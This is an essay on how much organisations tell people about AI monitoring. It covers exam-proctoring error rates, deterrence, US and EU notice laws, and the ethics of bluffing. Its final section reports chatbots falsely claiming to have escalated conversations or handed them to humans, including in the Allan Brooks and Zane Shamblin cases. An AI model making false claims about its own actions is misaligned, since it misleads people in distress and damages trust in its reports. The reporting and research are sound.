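In a hypothetical online exam, software flags 20% of the students who cheat and 5% of those who don't. A member of staff checks every flag and upholds 75% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. A student who cheats therefore has a 15% chance of a penalty, and an honest student has a 0.5% chance. The university could choose how much of this to tell students.

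| Notice | A would-be cheat's estimate of p | What an honest student learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare: "AI monitors this exam" | Almost anything, depending on what she believes about AI | Very little |
| With purpose: adds that the software looks for phones and other people, and that cheats fail the course | Probably higher for phones, lower for tricks not on the list | What to avoid |
| Full: adds the error rates and the human check | About 15%, if she reads and believes it | That her own risk is about 0.5% |

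Whether the full notice deters less than the bare one depends on the penalty. The student in the earlier Proctorio example, who valued cheating at 100 and faced expulsion, needed a p of only 2% to stay honest, so the true figure of 15% is enough to deter her. If she would only fail the course, a loss of 500, p has to exceed 20%. The full notice then fails to deter her, but the bare notice works if it leads her to imagine that the software catches 60% of cheats. Exaggeration adds deterrence only when the chance of being caught needed to deter someone lies between the real chance and the one she imagines.

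The compliance formula also ignores the chance that an honest student is punished. Being honest lowers a student's risk only by the difference between a cheat's chance of punishment and an honest student's. If the university punished everyone the software flagged, that difference would be 15 percentage points (20 minus 5). With the human check, it is 14.5 (15 minus 0.5). The check therefore barely weakens deterrence, but it cuts an honest student's risk to a tenth. In a class of 1,000 with 100 cheats, it would reduce the number of students wrongly punished from 45 to four or five.

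### What happens when the wording changes

No experiment seems to have compared all three notices for the same detector, but some earlier experiments varied one part of the message. Firms in the Uruguayan tax trial and students in the charity experiment reacted about as much to modest claims about detection as to bold ones. If exam students react similarly, the full notice would weaken deterrence less than the formula predicts. They might not, because "the software misses four cheats in five" draws attention to a weakness, unlike "you have a 15% chance of a penalty".

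Telling people what an AI system is for and whether a person checks its decisions may matter too. People who imagined AI monitoring in a call centre minded it less when its only purpose was to help them. People also adapted less to an AI assessor when they heard that a person would make the final decision.

Participants in experiments usually have to read what the researcher gives them, but elsewhere many people don't read what they are given. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network, and 74% skipped its privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour. Nearly everyone missed a clause in the terms of service that demanded their first-born child as payment. More students would surely read a short exam notice, but if the university puts the error rates at the bottom of a long policy,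 most will see only the line about AI, and the full notice will affect them the same way as the bare one.

People who read a system's accuracy figures may misunderstand them. In 1998, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors problems about what a positive medical test meant. The doctors reached the right answer about 10% of the time when the problem used percentages and 46% of the time when it used counts of people. A notice about software that detects exam cheating should therefore avoid "95% specificity" and say something like "if 100 students in a class of 1,000 cheat, the software will flag 65 people, and 45 of them will have done nothing wrong".

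### What notice laws require

As of late 2026, the main notice laws in Europe and the United States mostly require organisations to disclose that a system exists, and sometimes its purpose or logic. None of the laws discussed below clearly requires organisations to tell the people they use a system to assess how often it is wrong.

| Rule | Applies from | What people must be able to learn | Error rates? |
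|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chatbots and emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | That they are dealing with such a system | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems at work and in education | 2 December 2027 | That the system is used on them | No |
| EU data protection law, fully automated decisions | May 2018 | The logic, significance and likely consequences | Not expressly |
| New York City hiring law | July 2023 | That the employer uses a tool, and the results of a bias audit | Only differences between groups |
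| Illinois employment law | 1 January 2026 | That the employer uses AI | No |
| Colorado law on automated decisions | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | That a tool is in use, and the reasons for a bad outcome | Apparently not |

This year's delays did not affect the AI Act's duties to tell people about chatbots and emotion recognition, according to the law firm COBALT. These duties have exceptions for some lawful uses in fighting crime. Employers will also have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but that duty is in a part of the Act that now starts in December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

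The Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to include accuracy figures in the instructions for whoever operates the system. A university will therefore learn how often its exam software is wrong, but the Act entitles its students to learn only that the software is being used on them.

EU data protection law goes further by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, how it used her data to reach the result, and that a formula alone is not enough. But this right mainly covers serious decisions that a machine makes alone. If the university adds a human check that can really change the outcome, it protects honest students better and may have to explain less to them.

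DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that New York City's law requires employers to publish a yearly independent bias audit of their hiring tools and to notify candidates. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, but it does not test whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose applicants at random would do very well on the audit because it would select every group at about the same rate.

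Enforcement has also been poor. State auditors called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city's agency had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). Applicants who never hear about the tool have no reason to complain, so the employers who most need investigating may attract the fewest complaints. The agency has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research on how such tools affect employees, which could provide some of the missing evidence.

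Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when AI will analyse a video interview, explain how the AI works and get their consent, according to JD Supra's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations*. Since January 2026, the state has also required notice of AI in other employment decisions. Draft rules would have made employers describe how they use the technology and what kinds of data it considers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), but the state temporarily withdrew the draft in June. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) cautions that the law still applies and that it is unclear what a valid notice must contain.

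In May 2026, Colorado repealed a broad AI law that had not yet taken effect and replaced it with a narrower one. A pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It requires organisations to notify people before a tool influences an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them, and to explain a bad outcome within 30 days. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation (Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, 2026). The law also provides for human review, according to Proskauer. A rejected applicant can do more with an explanation of her own case than with a general notice, but the explanation comes too late to correct any wrong guess she made about how the AI would assess her.

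Laws that require only a bare notice therefore do little to help readers tell an honest employer from a bluffer.

### Is a useful bluff wrong?

If a bare notice can deter cheats better than a full one, a university might be tempted to go further and claim to use software that doesn't exist. The case for doing so is better than it may seem. In the example, real software with no human check would flag 45 honest students, while fictitious software would flag nobody and record nobody's bedroom. The claim takes only one line of text, and if it stops 100 students from cheating, everyone who earned their degree honestly benefits. Defenders of such bluffs can add that cheats who read a real system's published error rates learn how little they have to fear.

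That last argument does not distinguish between two kinds of information. A cheat can use a list of blind spots, such as a phone propped below the webcam, to avoid detection, whereas an overall detection rate only lets her estimate her chance of being caught. The university could publish the rate and keep the list secret. Publishing the rate would weaken deterrence only where the true chance of being caught was too low to deter cheats.

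Critics of bluffing can appeal to Immanuel Kant's publicity test from *Perpetual Peace* (1795), which holds that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if making it public would defeat it. A policy that works only while people are deceived cannot be justified to them, because the justification would end the deception. The university, for example, could not justify its bluff to students without revealing that it has no software.

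The test allows some secrets. A city could announce that 10 of its 100 roadside boxes contain speed cameras, and that it moves the cameras around. Drivers wouldn't know which boxes were empty, but they would know the policy and could vote against it. If the city claimed that all 100 boxes worked, it would fail the test.

A defender might reply that people could openly approve a general rule that permits some bluffs, much as volunteers accept that psychologists may mislead them and explain afterwards. That is fair, but it also weakens the case for lying. The call-centre agent needed only a p of 0.10 to stay polite. If her manager monitored one team in ten and said so, without revealing which, p would be about 0.108. He could deter rudeness honestly for roughly a tenth of the cost of monitoring everyone, so the lie saves him only that tenth. A bluffer needs the lie when he can't afford even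 a little real monitoring, or when the penalty is too small for the true odds of detection to deter people.

Harm to innocent people is a stronger objection to bluffing in some settings than in others. A detector that doesn't exist can't flag anyone, but half of the innocent students confessed in the experiment with an invented camera recording, and some visa holders gave up lawful protest for fear of being watched. A bluff is closest to harmless when everyone knows exactly what it forbids, innocent people lose nothing by obeying, and nobody later cites the imaginary evidence. A claim that an AI can detect disloyalty meets none of these conditions. A false sign about cameras in a shop may meet all of them, at least until a guard tells a customer that she was filmed stealing.

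An exposed bluff also harms people who never bluffed. After students discover that one university lied about having software, a neighbouring university will find it harder to persuade them that its own system is real. The bluffer doesn't suffer all of this harm, so he has an incentive to bluff more often than is good for everyone, even by the standards of people who defend bluffing.

### Sharing the figures without publishing the weaknesses

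Honest students want to know how often the cheating-detection software flags people like them and how many flags staff later dismiss, while cheats want to know how many cheats it misses. The university could publish the false alarm figures and give the detection rate and blind spots only to an independent auditor. The auditor would be essential, because software that never flagged anyone would have no false alarms.

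A student facing an accusation should get more information than the public does, including the detection rate. She and the panel hearing her case need it to work out how much a flag proves. The Court of Justice adopted a similar compromise in the credit scoring case. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person affected may see.

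Confidential disclosure protects people only if someone competent examines what the organisation discloses. In New York, the city's agency missed nearly all of the problems that the state's auditors found. An auditor who checked only for bias would also miss a detector that was equally useless for everyone.

### Chatbots that falsely claim to have alerted someone

Chatbots can make false claims about monitoring that nobody at the company decided to make. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, that he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the fate of the world depended. When he realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT told him it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks asked for proof and, according to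 Futurism, ChatGPT told him that the conversation had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag.

ChatGPT had no way to send the conversation for review. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found its messages so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. An ordinary user would have had little chance of working this out from the messages alone.

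Brooks wanted OpenAI to read the conversation, so these claims reassured him rather than threatening him. False reassurance does a different kind of harm, because someone who thinks help is coming may stop looking for it. Brooks did also write to OpenAI's support staff, but Nolan reports that their replies were largely generic and included advice about personalisation settings.

The danger is greater when a life is at risk. In *‘You’re not rushing. You’re just ready’*, Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera report on Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old American who died by suicide in July 2025. Earlier that month, ChatGPT had told him it was letting a human take over. When he asked whether it could really do that, it said it could not. On the night he died, it again said a human would take over. His parents, who are suing OpenAI, say in their lawsuit that ChatGPT does not appear to offer this feature.

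*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines similar claims in the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers used an AI to label 391,562 messages, and one label marked messages in which a chatbot implied access, actions or commitments that it could not plausibly have. The AI's labels matched the researchers' own about 78% of the time. All 19 people had received false claims about the chatbot's sentience or abilities. Conversations tended to continue for longer after a false claim about abilities, although this doesn't show that the claims kept people talking. Because the researchers selected people who had reported harm, the study cannot show how often other users see such messages.

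Companies report some users to the police, which makes a false claim easier to believe. Moore and colleagues note that in August 2025 OpenAI described plans to pass conversations to human reviewers when users indicated a risk of physical harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), OpenAI reported over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown. Even if ChatGPT had only 500 million users, that would be about one referral for every 2.5 million users.

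Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also contacted the police. In September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. According to an arrest report cited in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), automated systems flagged her messages, and staff then reviewed and reported them. The sheriff said she had described using AI like a diary. In an earlier case, a man whom Anthropic reported for threatening its chief executive said he had been joking. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic has not published its threshold for making such reports, but does not object to either one.

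Claimed capabilities are even harder to tell from real ones when a chatbot has access to a user's accounts. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) describes one user's unconfirmed claim that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a linked Gmail account. Someone who reads "I have reported this conversation" therefore can't tell whether it is true. A person in distress might stop writing for fear that the police will come, or wait for a counsellor whom nobody has called.

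OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT now responds better to people in distress, directs them to professional help and encourages breaks. Kuznia and colleagues add that the company expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and introduced parental controls. In October 2026, it announced plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence. Ending a conversation would be an action the software could really take, but none of these changes, as the news reports describe them, deals specifically with false claims to have alerted someone.

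A company could address that problem by having a separate system, rather than the language model, send such messages. This system would display a notice, with a time and a reference number, only after a staff member had received the conversation. The company could then tell users not to believe any similar claim in the chatbot's own replies, and test how often the chatbot still made one.

Lawmakers could also require the human help that ChatGPT falsely promised. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a bill called the PAUSE Act would require companies to stop a companion chatbot from replying after a user's second credible crisis message within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the message. This would work only with enough moderators. If a company received 10,000 such cases a day and each took ten minutes, it would need more than 200 moderators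 working eight-hour shifts. If the moderators fell behind, users in crisis would have to wait.
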